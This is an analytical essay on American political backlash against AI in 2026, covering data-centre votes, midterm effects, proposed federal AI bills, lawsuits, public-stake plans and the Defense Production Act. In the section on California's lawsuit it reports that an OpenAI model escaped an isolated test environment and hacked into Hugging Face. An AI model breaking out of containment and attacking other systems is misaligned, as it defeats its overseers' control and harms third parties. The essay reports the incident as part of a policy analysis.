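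Persily thinks wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centres, but also warns against treating worries about bills and water as irrational. A voter can have both concerns. Data centres are one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on, so they may attract discontent about AI that people have few other ways to express.

### Organisers, protesters and donors

Public discontent reaches the ballot only if somebody drafts a measure and then collects signatures or persuades a council. In some places, people with experience of earlier campaigns could do this. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to a fight that Black environmental organisers had already been waging for years. AI gave these organisers a new and unpopular target, but they had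 built their networks before chatbots were widely known. Scenarios in which the public's response starts with the first AI layoffs leave out this earlier organising.

Street protest about AI itself is harder to measure. The Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll (Ortutay and Sanders) includes a photograph from 5 October of what the caption calls a "small group" holding signs before a hearing on AI safety at New York City Hall. One photograph is poor evidence about protests elsewhere. A town vote takes much less effort than a march, so the ballot results are compatible with very small crowds.

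The AI industry organised too, mainly by funding political groups. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in August 2025. Its affiliated groups, which include super PACs, backed candidates from both parties. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories.

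A group's success rate is hard to interpret, because the group can raise it by backing candidates who are already sure to win or lower it by entering only close races. Donors can also have influence without changing any election result, for example if a politician stays quiet about AI because a well-funded group might attack anyone who speaks up. Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, expects AI companies to keep giving to both parties to secure weak regulation.

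### Divisions inside both parties

Republicans are the more obviously divided party. Their president opposes slowing AI down, but 54% of Republican adults think it is moving too fast. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

Democrats agree more about the dangers of AI than about what to do. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres a main issue in his Senate campaign and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also grew more sceptical of data centres. But Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, opposes a national ban on building them because parts of the country want the investment. He also admitted that policymakers do not yet have strong answers to workers' fears of losing their jobs. He mentioned training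 and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but noted that it is hard to tell when automation has caused a layoff.

Voters in both parties want AI kept under human control and workers protected, according to the AP-NORC poll. They disagree more about whether the government should prioritise limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. A candidate who opposes data centres over water use may therefore appeal to different voters from one who opposes them over power bills.

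### Did AI shape the midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress. Chow argues that anger over data centres helped shape key races, and Brown's victory over Husted is the best example. Brown campaigned on data centres in the state with the most ballot measures about them.

The election result can also be explained with little reference to AI. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters seemed tired of Trump and frustrated with him, based on a nationwide Associated Press poll of people who voted. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes a broad coalition united against Trump but divided over which issues matter most. Democrats also did well nationwide, so we can't tell from Brown's result in Ohio how many votes the issue of data centres added.

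Cygnal's figure gives a rough upper limit on AI's direct effect. If the 1% of voters moved mainly by AI had all switched from Republican to Democratic candidates, they would have shifted the average margin by two points. The real shift was probably smaller, since Democrats worry more about AI and many of these voters would have chosen a Democrat anyway. Two points can decide a close race, and these voters might be more common in places like Ohio, but a shift of that size could hardly explain a sweeping national victory.

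The stronger evidence for AI's political influence is what candidates said before the vote. Mamo saw the change in Abbott and Shapiro as a response to public resistance, though he had not seen either governor's private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so their races do not show whether the change helped them, but the change does suggest that politicians in both parties thought it might. Elected officials can respond to an issue long before it decides an election, because they would rather act early than wait to learn how much it matters to voters.

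On this evidence, AI probably had a small effect on who won, a larger one on what candidates promised, and a decisive one in dozens of local votes.

### *AI 2027*'s forecasts beside the record

Some of the political events in *AI 2027* now have real counterparts, although few of the measures match exactly.

| Indicator | In *AI 2027* | What happened in 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to AI companies | Net approval of the leading company is −35% in July 2027 | 24% trust the leaders of AI companies and 74% have little or no trust in them (September) | About right or too low, and too late |
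| Salience | 20% call AI the most important problem in October 2027 | 6% put AI in their top two issues (June); 1% said it drove their vote (November) | Looks too high, but not yet due |
| Protest | 10,000 people march in Washington in late 2026 | A small group at New York City Hall (October) | Too little evidence to judge |
| Congress | Legislators can subpoena administration officials by October 2027 | The opposition wins control of Congress (November) | On course |
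| Demand to stop AI | Most voters want it to stop by March 2028 | 30% want to stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% want to slow down (September) | Not yet due |

How closely the scenario matches real hostility to AI depends on the poll question. Subtracting negative answers from positive ones gives −50 for trust in AI leaders, −43 for Pew's question about concern and excitement, and −19 for Quinnipiac's question about harm and good in daily life. The scenario's −35 falls inside that range. But the real public became this hostile about ten months earlier than in the scenario, and without the events that cause the hostility there, such as an announcement of AGI. Pew's figures suggest that much of the shift had happened by 2023.

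*AI 2027* looks weaker on salience. To reach the scenario's figure on time, AI would have to go from a marginal issue to the top concern of a fifth of Americans in less than a year. A leak like the one in the story might cause that shift, but real warnings about rogue agents in 2026 did not bring AI close to that level by November. The AI Futures Project's separate forecast for 2027, that 4% of Americans would name AI as the most important problem, fits the record better.

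The scenario leaves out the 2026 midterms, which produced a new congressional majority. That majority takes over in January 2027, nine months before the scenario's subpoenas. On the scenario's timeline, it could question officials and company leaders while the fictional OpenBrain is still keeping its best models secret, if its members think AI is worth their time even though it drove 1% of votes.

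In the AP-NORC poll, 10% of adults had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for, and 21% to learn about a candidate or an issue. A tenth of adults is much smaller than the audience for television news but larger than the margin in many elections. These figures are another baseline that will matter if the 2028 election resembles the one in the slowdown ending, where a popular AI has instructions to improve the public mood.

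*AI 2027* anticipated anger about jobs, but it missed electricity bills, water use and nearby data centers, the grievances people voted on in 2026. The omission also weakens the scenario's explanation for why the public has so little influence. OpenBrain can hide a model from voters for months, and the president can ignore a poll, but a company can't hide a data center that uses as much power as a small city, and it often needs permission from local officials who live nearby.

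## How far a backlash can slow AI

Voters who reject a data centre may not slow AI. The effect depends on what the company does next, and above all on whether its researchers needed the extra computing power. Public pressure can delay AI in five main ways, most of which affect research inside laboratories only indirectly.

| Route | What it slows | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked data centres and power supplies | Growth of compute | Chips already running, and better software for them |
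| Limits on training or release | Research or products, depending on the wording | Research, if the limits cover only release |
| Liability and lawsuits | Practices that a court orders a company to change | Most work, until a ruling or a settlement |
| Slower adoption | Revenue and effects on jobs | Research, which may even gain spare chips |
| Dearer capital | Future construction | Chips that companies have already paid for |

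### Blocked data centres

Opponents have had their most visible success against construction. They blocked or delayed at least 75 American data-centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion (The Online Citizen, *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects*, 2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, Fortune (2026) reports.

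These totals are a weaker measure of lost compute than they seem. Data Center Watch adds blocked and delayed projects together, so a $2 billion data centre that opens six months late counts as much as one that is never built. It sells its project-level data instead of publishing them, which makes the split hard to check. Its first summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, did give separate figures, with $18 billion of projects blocked by opponents and another $46 billion delayed over two years. If the same proportions held in early 2026, about $37 billion of the $130 billion would be blocked and the rest delayed.

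The count also isn't compared with the total value of proposed projects, so a rise could reflect either a building boom or stronger opposition. Developers also abandon sites because of financing or a shortage of power, and when residents were fighting the project too, it is hard to tell which cause was decisive. The same is true of the American nuclear reactors that utilities cancelled in the 1970s and 1980s.

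State legislatures could do more than individual towns. Their members filed more than 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and politicians from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to impose one.

How much a backlash slows AI depends on whether companies lose compute once or lose some of its growth every year. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a company with 20% less compute than it planned is only about two months behind schedule, and one with half as much is six months behind. To cause a longer delay, opponents would have to block a large share of new construction year after year.

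In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how a lasting slowdown in compute growth would affect AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, which is how long a human would need to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while spending on research compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would stretch the doubling time to 14 months.

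OpenAI's own spending forecasts imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. In that case, AI that can complete a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder tasks would be delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

These are large effects, but the model assumes that compute is the only limit on research into better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. When they tested the theory on two families of open models, the results fit fairly well. But the models in each family used the same algorithms, so the test can't show how quickly AI researchers might improve those algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. If that feedback is strong enough, the growth equation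 described earlier implies that progress would keep accelerating after construction stopped. Blocking data centres would therefore delay AI the most if an explosion was unlikely anyway.

### Laws on training and release

A law can target research directly, but American state laws mostly don't. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a frontier safety bill passed in Illinois in 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks of this kind.

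A company can comply with a law that only requires it to report incidents and still train models as fast as before. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPS-BENCH* that under such a law, the authority that receives the reports has no power to order a pause, so the company can keep running a dangerous system. Faster or more detailed reports would not solve this problem.

Federal politicians have nevertheless tried to override state laws. One attempt, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in their draft Great American AI Act. According to Your AI Reference (2026), it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for compulsory federal audits of the largest developers. States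 would have kept their power over how people use AI. DLA Piper (2026) concluded that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It still aimed to replace differing state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senators had proposals ranging from a "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence, but none had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

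By early December, Congress had three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a change from June.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** relies on independent organisations to test models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
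- **The MONITOR Act** also uses independent testers, but companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies. They would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of research. Under it, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could limit how fast capabilities grow, limit inputs such as compute, or require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. An approval rule that covered only release would still let a company use its best unreleased model to build the next one, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

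For now, the federal system is voluntary on paper. A June 2026 executive order invited companies to submit models for a 30-day review but gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it at the time of CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In practice, the administration has sometimes gone further, such as by ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval rule as a formal version of the administration's current approach.

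### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can act without a new law. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November, less than four months after the disclosure.

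Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the safeguards it had strengthened and the reports it had published since the incident.

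The suit matters for research because the incident happened during testing. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court order on those practices could therefore apply to work that a law on model releases would not cover. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to children and adults who use ChatGPT. Those suits could change ChatGPT considerably without affecting how the company trains its next model.

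Even a lawsuit filed quickly can take years to resolve. Mississippi sued the tobacco industry in 1994, and the main settlement with 46 states came four and a half years later. A judge can order temporary changes much sooner, but California would have to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause harm. The threat of damages may make companies more careful in the meantime. That could slow research a little if they spend longer securing their test environments, or hardly at all if better monitoring is cheap.

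### Slower adoption and dearer capital

Customers and workers can slow the use of AI by boycotting products, bargaining over automation or demanding human service. Judging by the takeoff models, these tactics protect jobs more than they slow research. For example, a campaign could keep AI out of hospitals entirely yet have little effect on when AI automates AI research.

Investors may also respond to a backlash before officials do, as Morgan Stanley's warning about a "binding constraint" on data centres suggests. A developer that has borrowed $5 billion at 8% pays about $400 million in interest for each year that a dispute keeps its building closed. Lenders who see this happen to one project may charge more for the next. Over several years, higher borrowing costs could slow the growth of compute as much as a legal limit would. But companies would keep the chips they already own, so this would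 do little to stop a takeoff already under way on those chips.

### What turns pressure into law

Most AI bills fail, with or without public support. Le and colleagues checked their data against a federal record of 82,967 bills introduced in Congress since 2015. Of these, 558 concerned AI, and 14 of those, about one in forty, became law. Many of the bills were probably never serious attempts to legislate, so this rate is a low baseline and doesn't predict how any particular bill will fare.

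Le and colleagues published GPS-Bench in September 2026 to test how well AI models predict what happens to policies. In one part, they rated 11 real measures by how much the public cared about the problem (from 0 to 1, based on polls) and how much the measure would cost industry. This table groups their results by cost.

| Cost to industry | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 (salience 0.80–0.85) | 1 (salience 0.50) |
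| Medium | 2 (salience 0.50–0.55) | 0 |
| High | 1 (salience 0.50) | 4 (salience 0.40–0.53) |

The three measures that were both popular and cheap for industry all passed. They covered election deepfakes, robocalls that use AI voices, and sexual images made without consent. The expensive measures that failed included a proposal to combine licensing of frontier models with liability, and a comprehensive federal AI law. Le and colleagues conclude that governments adopt measures that address a concrete public concern at low cost to industry.

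Eleven cases are very weak evidence for this. If popular, cheap measures passed only half the time, all three in the sample would still pass one time in eight. If cost made no difference, chance alone would produce a split between costly and cheaper measures at least this uneven about one time in fifteen. Le and colleagues also assigned the cost ratings themselves.

A bigger problem for predicting a backlash is that the sample includes no measure that was both very popular and very expensive. It therefore can't show what happens when the public cares intensely about a rule that would cost AI companies a great deal, which is the situation a large backlash would create.

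Le and colleagues explored that situation by having language models play politicians, voters and companies. In ordinary conditions, the simulated chance of adopting a licence for frontier training was 8%. It rose to 82% after an attack on the power grid and 72% when people blamed AI for high unemployment. Le and colleagues warn that these numbers are not predictions. The Hugging Face break-in was a real AI incident, though much less harmful than a grid attack. More than four months later, it had contributed to stronger bills but no federal law.

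The European Union is a better-documented case of cost outweighing public concern. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Most of those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They were postponed because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and because the European Commission wanted to reduce the burden on business. Europeans were still worried about AI, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found them more nervous about it than people in Asia or Latin America.

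The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, with effect from 2 December 2026. Lawmakers tightened the rules on a vivid harm that few legitimate businesses profit from, while delaying rules that many companies would have had to pay to follow. This fits the pattern in GPS-Bench, but it is only one more case. Neither change does much to slow a takeoff, because the AI Act largely exempts research that companies do before putting a system on the market.

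If this pattern holds, the laws that pass most easily will be the ones that affect research least. A ban on fake images barely affects a leading laboratory, whereas a limit on training restricts the work its future income depends on. Supporters of such a limit need much more pressure, sustained for longer.

They also have to agree on what they want. Pressure on Congress was already mounting in September, but *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers about what to do. That disagreement makes it hard to pass a law, because most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they will still need Republican support to override a veto by a president who opposes a slowdown.

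Bills from the current Congress expire when it ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts will have to introduce them again. The SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan proposal of the three, with one Republican backer.

### An example of political lag

Suppose the public becomes alarmed in the first month of a takeoff. Congress takes 12 months to pass a law, and the law takes effect 18 months later, the delay the SAFE AI Act sets for most of its measures. The law would then start to apply at month 30, a year after the end of an 18-month takeoff.

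In a 60-month takeoff, the law binds halfway through. If it cuts the speed of progress by a third, the remaining 30 months of work take 45 months, and the whole takeoff lasts 75. When progress would otherwise be steady, the general formula is:

added months = (*T* − *L*) × *c* / (1 − *c*)

*T* is the length of the takeoff without a law, *L* is the political lag and *c* is the share of speed that the law removes. If *L* is longer than *T*, the law does not lengthen the takeoff. The table also shows an emergency order that takes effect as soon as Congress passes the law. In both cases, the rule cuts speed by a third.

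| Takeoff without a law | Added by a law that binds at month 30 | Added by an order that binds at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0 months | 3 months |
| 36 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| 60 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| 120 months | 45 months | 54 months |

In takeoffs of up to about five years, when a rule takes effect can matter as much as how strong it is. The SAFE AI Act partly addresses this, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. In an 18-month takeoff, a complete halt at month 12 could add far more than three months, depending on how long the government kept it in place.

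Even a short delay may be valuable if it comes at the right time. Gan places three-quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff, so a delay ordered at month 12 would take effect before most of the dangerous work began.

Alarm could also begin earlier. If it began a year before the takeoff, the law in the example would take effect at month 18 of the takeoff, still just too late for the fast version. But 12 months is optimistic for a contested bill, and the start date can slip after a law passes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main requirements for high-risk systems will now take effect in December 2027, more than six and a half years later.

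### Moving, rushing and holding back

Companies can respond to restrictions by moving, but even a successful move takes time. A data center developer that loses one county's approval can apply in another, although opposition groups are now active in 49 states. It can also build abroad, but it still needs land, electricity and chips, and the US government controls exports of the most advanced chips to some countries.

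Whether developers can avoid a law by moving abroad depends on what it covers. Le and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs. A developer can avoid it by renting computers overseas, and higher penalties at home would not help because the foreign provider has no duty to report. They suggest reporting across borders, or requiring cloud providers to identify their customers in a way that follows the developer abroad. A law that applies to a company wherever it trains its models would be harder to escape than one that applies to a building. Relocation is therefore a stronger objection to blocking data centres than to the kind of limits in the SAFE AI Act.

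A long gap between a law's passage and its start date could also lead AI companies to bring forward their largest training runs, before the law applies. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that landowners in North Carolina reacted similarly to the prospect of regulation, cutting pines early when an endangered woodpecker lived nearby because its arrival on their land would have restricted logging.

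In the 60-month example, if companies work 10% faster during the 18 months before the law binds, the law adds about 12 months instead of 15. Companies would have to speed up by more than half to cancel the delay, which would be difficult if they were already racing each other. Rushing before the deadline is a greater danger for a law that restricts only new training runs, since a company could finish one very capable model in time and use it for research for years afterwards.

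Fear of China is a more serious objection because it can stop a law from passing. In Gan's model, the United States would have some room to slow down alone, since a rival six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, about 81% of the rival's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source disappears as the gap closes. But a rival with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. These figures, like Gan's others, are illustrative.

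The timing of a slowdown also matters. In the same model, some domestic safety rules reduce the risk from the leading country's AI but increase the risk for the world, because they slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when the rival can catch up and its systems are very capable but less safe. Rules that reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly. A law delayed by political lag can only slow the later stages, so it is more likely to increase the risk for the world than one that Congress passes early.

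Companies might also slow down before a law requires it, either to avoid building something they would soon have to shut down or to persuade Congress that a law is unnecessary. If they worked 10% slower during the same 18 months, the law in the 60-month example would add almost 18 months. If they persuaded Congress not to legislate, their early restraint could replace a law that would have lasted longer.

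The best recent example is an accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates to carry it out, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

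Those deadlines fall within about five months of the accord, which is far quicker than legislation. It is hard to know whether the companies were responding to voters, the bills in Congress, the president or their own concerns about safety. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five commitments limits how fast a company trains new models or how much of its research is done by AI systems, so a company could meet every deadline without slowing down.

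## Whether a backlash spreads power or concentrates it

A backlash that hardly slows AI could still change who controls it. Voters who are angry at a few technology companies often want those companies to have less power. Regulators, courts, states and public shareholders might each get a share of that power, or a president might get most of it.

One way to judge whether a reform spreads power is to check whether it increases the number of independent people and institutions that could stop a dangerous use of AI. Sharing the profits is not enough, because millions of people can receive a payment without having any say over the company that funds it.

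### Public stakes and dividends

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. Under the bill, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into a public fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. An annual payout of 5% would give every American more than $1,000.

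A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could use those votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Congress would draw up a bipartisan list of names, the president would nominate members from it, and the Senate would confirm them.

Two candidates for Congress had related plans. Alex Bores, a Democrat running for the House in New York, proposed an "AI dividend" that would start only if AI displaced workers on a meaningful scale (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*). Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, backed Sanders's bill and also wanted the public to choose most of the directors of leading AI companies (Abdul for Senate, *First, Do No Harm*).

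President Trump likes the idea of a public stake too. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him calling it a "partnership in this revolution". As of June, the White House had not disclosed how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with its shares (Fortune, 2026).

| Plan | Public stake | Who would use the public's votes | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|---|
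| Sanders | 50% | A seven-member commission | Payments to everyone, and perhaps public services later |
| El-Sayed | 50% | Public directors, with a majority on each board | Payments to everyone; a separate automation tax would help workers |
| Bores | Unspecified | No voting role described | Payments, job training and oversight of AI |
| Trump | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The commerce secretary favours a national fund, the treasury secretary children's investment accounts |

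Bores's plan mainly spreads income. Sanders's would also spread control, because the commission, with half the votes, could block a proposal that needs a majority but would need other shareholders to pass one. Seven commissioners are still a very small group, and Sanders himself complains that fewer than a dozen "oligarchs" decide the future of AI. The improvement would come from how the commissioners were chosen and how hard they were to remove. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of two independent employment boards while their lawsuits continued, so a president might be able to dismiss commissioners too.

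Because of the dividend, households would also lose money if the commission slowed AI down. If a slowdown cut share prices by 30%, a family of four would lose about $1,200 a year. Citizens in *AI 2040* face a similar temptation to oppose a slowdown, since their dividend rises with the production of compute.

Trump's version could concentrate power. The federal government already owns stakes in 40 companies, which *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) calls bids for control with no exit strategy. In August 2025 the government became Intel's largest shareholder by taking 9.9% of the company, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. The legal basis for such deals is unclear. At a Senate hearing described in Lawfare, Senator Jack Reed pointed out that the Defense Production Act, one of the laws the Pentagon had apparently relied on, doesn't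 mention equity. If no law sets out who may use a stake and for what purpose, the president's officials make those decisions.

Companies may have their own reasons to offer the government a stake. *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (Masnick, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5%. A government with a 5% stake makes money when the company grows and loses money when a regulator blocks a release, so offering a stake could get a company more lenient treatment.

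### Breaking up companies and licensing models

El-Sayed would make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give up their controlling interests in leading AI developers, and Sanders's bill would make companies separate their AI business from their other businesses. Either rule would stop one company from controlling both a powerful model and the services through which most people use it, and might also create more competing laboratories. That would spread power but make a slowdown harder to arrange.

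Breaking up companies through the courts takes years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, then declined in September 2025 to make it sell its Chrome browser. The case took almost five years to reach that decision, longer than the whole takeoff lasts in many forecasts.

Licensing adds another party that can block a model's release. El-Sayed wants an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test leading models, and says that nobody lets drug companies test their own drugs. But drug companies run and pay for most of their own trials, and the FDA reviews the results. An AI agency that did its own testing would be more independent than the FDA, but it would need its own computers and experts. El-Sayed would also require AI that builds other AI to pass the same safety review as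 the models it produces, which could affect research inside the laboratory.

The agency's place in government matters as much as its powers. The main bills in Congress would put the agency in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. An official who can block a dangerous model could also block a safe one made by a company that had criticised the White House.

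Licensing could also protect the companies that voters are angry at. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found a similar pattern after the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as California does by regulating only the developers of the most capable models.

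Public anger can also encourage secrecy. California sued OpenAI after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The suit may be justified, but other companies could conclude that disclosing an incident is dangerous. If they hide incidents, fewer people will know enough to object. Aviation regulators address this problem by waiving penalties for many accidental violations that pilots report promptly. A similar rule for AI would have to exclude reckless conduct, or companies could escape responsibility for it by reporting it.

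### What the Defense Production Act allows

Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership or control of a company. Discussions of how a president might do this to an AI company usually turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950, the law the president in *AI 2027* uses to merge OpenBrain's rivals into it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three remaining parts:

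- **Title I** lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fulfil them before other orders. It also covers the allocation of materials, services and facilities.
- **Title III** lets the president support production with loans, purchases and subsidies.
- **Title VII** contains definitions and other powers, such as the authority to make voluntary agreements with industry.

Congress let several of the original titles expire, including one on labour disputes, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The remaining titles do not typically let the government seize a company, according to Business Today (2026). Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills without authority from Congress in April 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later.

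In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that how far the Act applies to AI depends on exactly what the government demands. The table also includes questions about ownership and management that came up later in the year.

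| What a president might demand | How well the Act supports it |
|---|---|
| Priority access to an existing model | Well established |
| Reports on training and safety tests | The Biden administration required these under Title VII |
| An existing model without the company's limits on its use | Contested, though the broad wording favours the government |
| A model retrained to remove its safeguards | Doubtful, because this looks like a new product |
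| Computing power moved from one company to another | The wording is broad, but presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War |
| Shares in a company, or a new chief executive | No clear authority |

A threat can work even if the government would lose in court. Rozenshtein thinks the government may be relying on the legal uncertainty, since a company that ignores an order faces criminal penalties. In Anthropic's case, the administration apparently dropped the threat within days. Instead, it declared the company a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government, which Lawfare argues went beyond the relevant law.

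The Act came up again in November. Pentagon leaders discussed using it to pressure Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to a Washington Post story summarised in Raw Story's *Hegseth's Pentagon floated stunning intervention to force ousted CEO's return* (2026). A Pentagon official denied the conversations took place, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not seen them as a threat. Huang did return, but the episode is at best weak evidence that the Act influenced the decision.

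Presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act for purposes well beyond weapons. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for the 2027 budget year, more than twice what Congress has provided since 2020.

Some of the recent money has gone to energy projects with Republican backing, several of them in districts or states with close races. In October, for example, the administration announced $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, where state officials have opposed it (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). The administration often justified such projects as a way to lower energy costs. Anger about electricity bills, one of the main complaints against data centres, can therefore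 give a president a reason to spend more money with few conditions from Congress. The extra electricity could even make it easier to build more data centres.

Congress can take these powers back by letting the Act expire. It has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. A House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit is weaker than it looks, because the president declares the first two and a cabinet member declares the third.

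### A backlash with a leader

Most proposals for regulation assume that voters will ask for something moderate. *Artificial Debates* calls this naive. It predicts that an opportunistic political force will notice how many people dislike AI and build a professional movement around a demand to ban it. The essay gives three reasons:

1. Radical messages are easier to communicate. A promise to stop companies taking people's jobs beats a promise of well-designed retraining.
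2. Many voters are already convinced. In a British survey, two groups that the pollsters called Alarmed Populists and Disengaged Traditionalists made up 45% of the population, and 97% and 83% of them were concerned about AI. The most pro-AI group was almost evenly split between excitement and concern.
3. Nobody has given the public a good answer to the question of why companies are building AI at all, especially when the builders themselves warn about lost jobs and human extinction.

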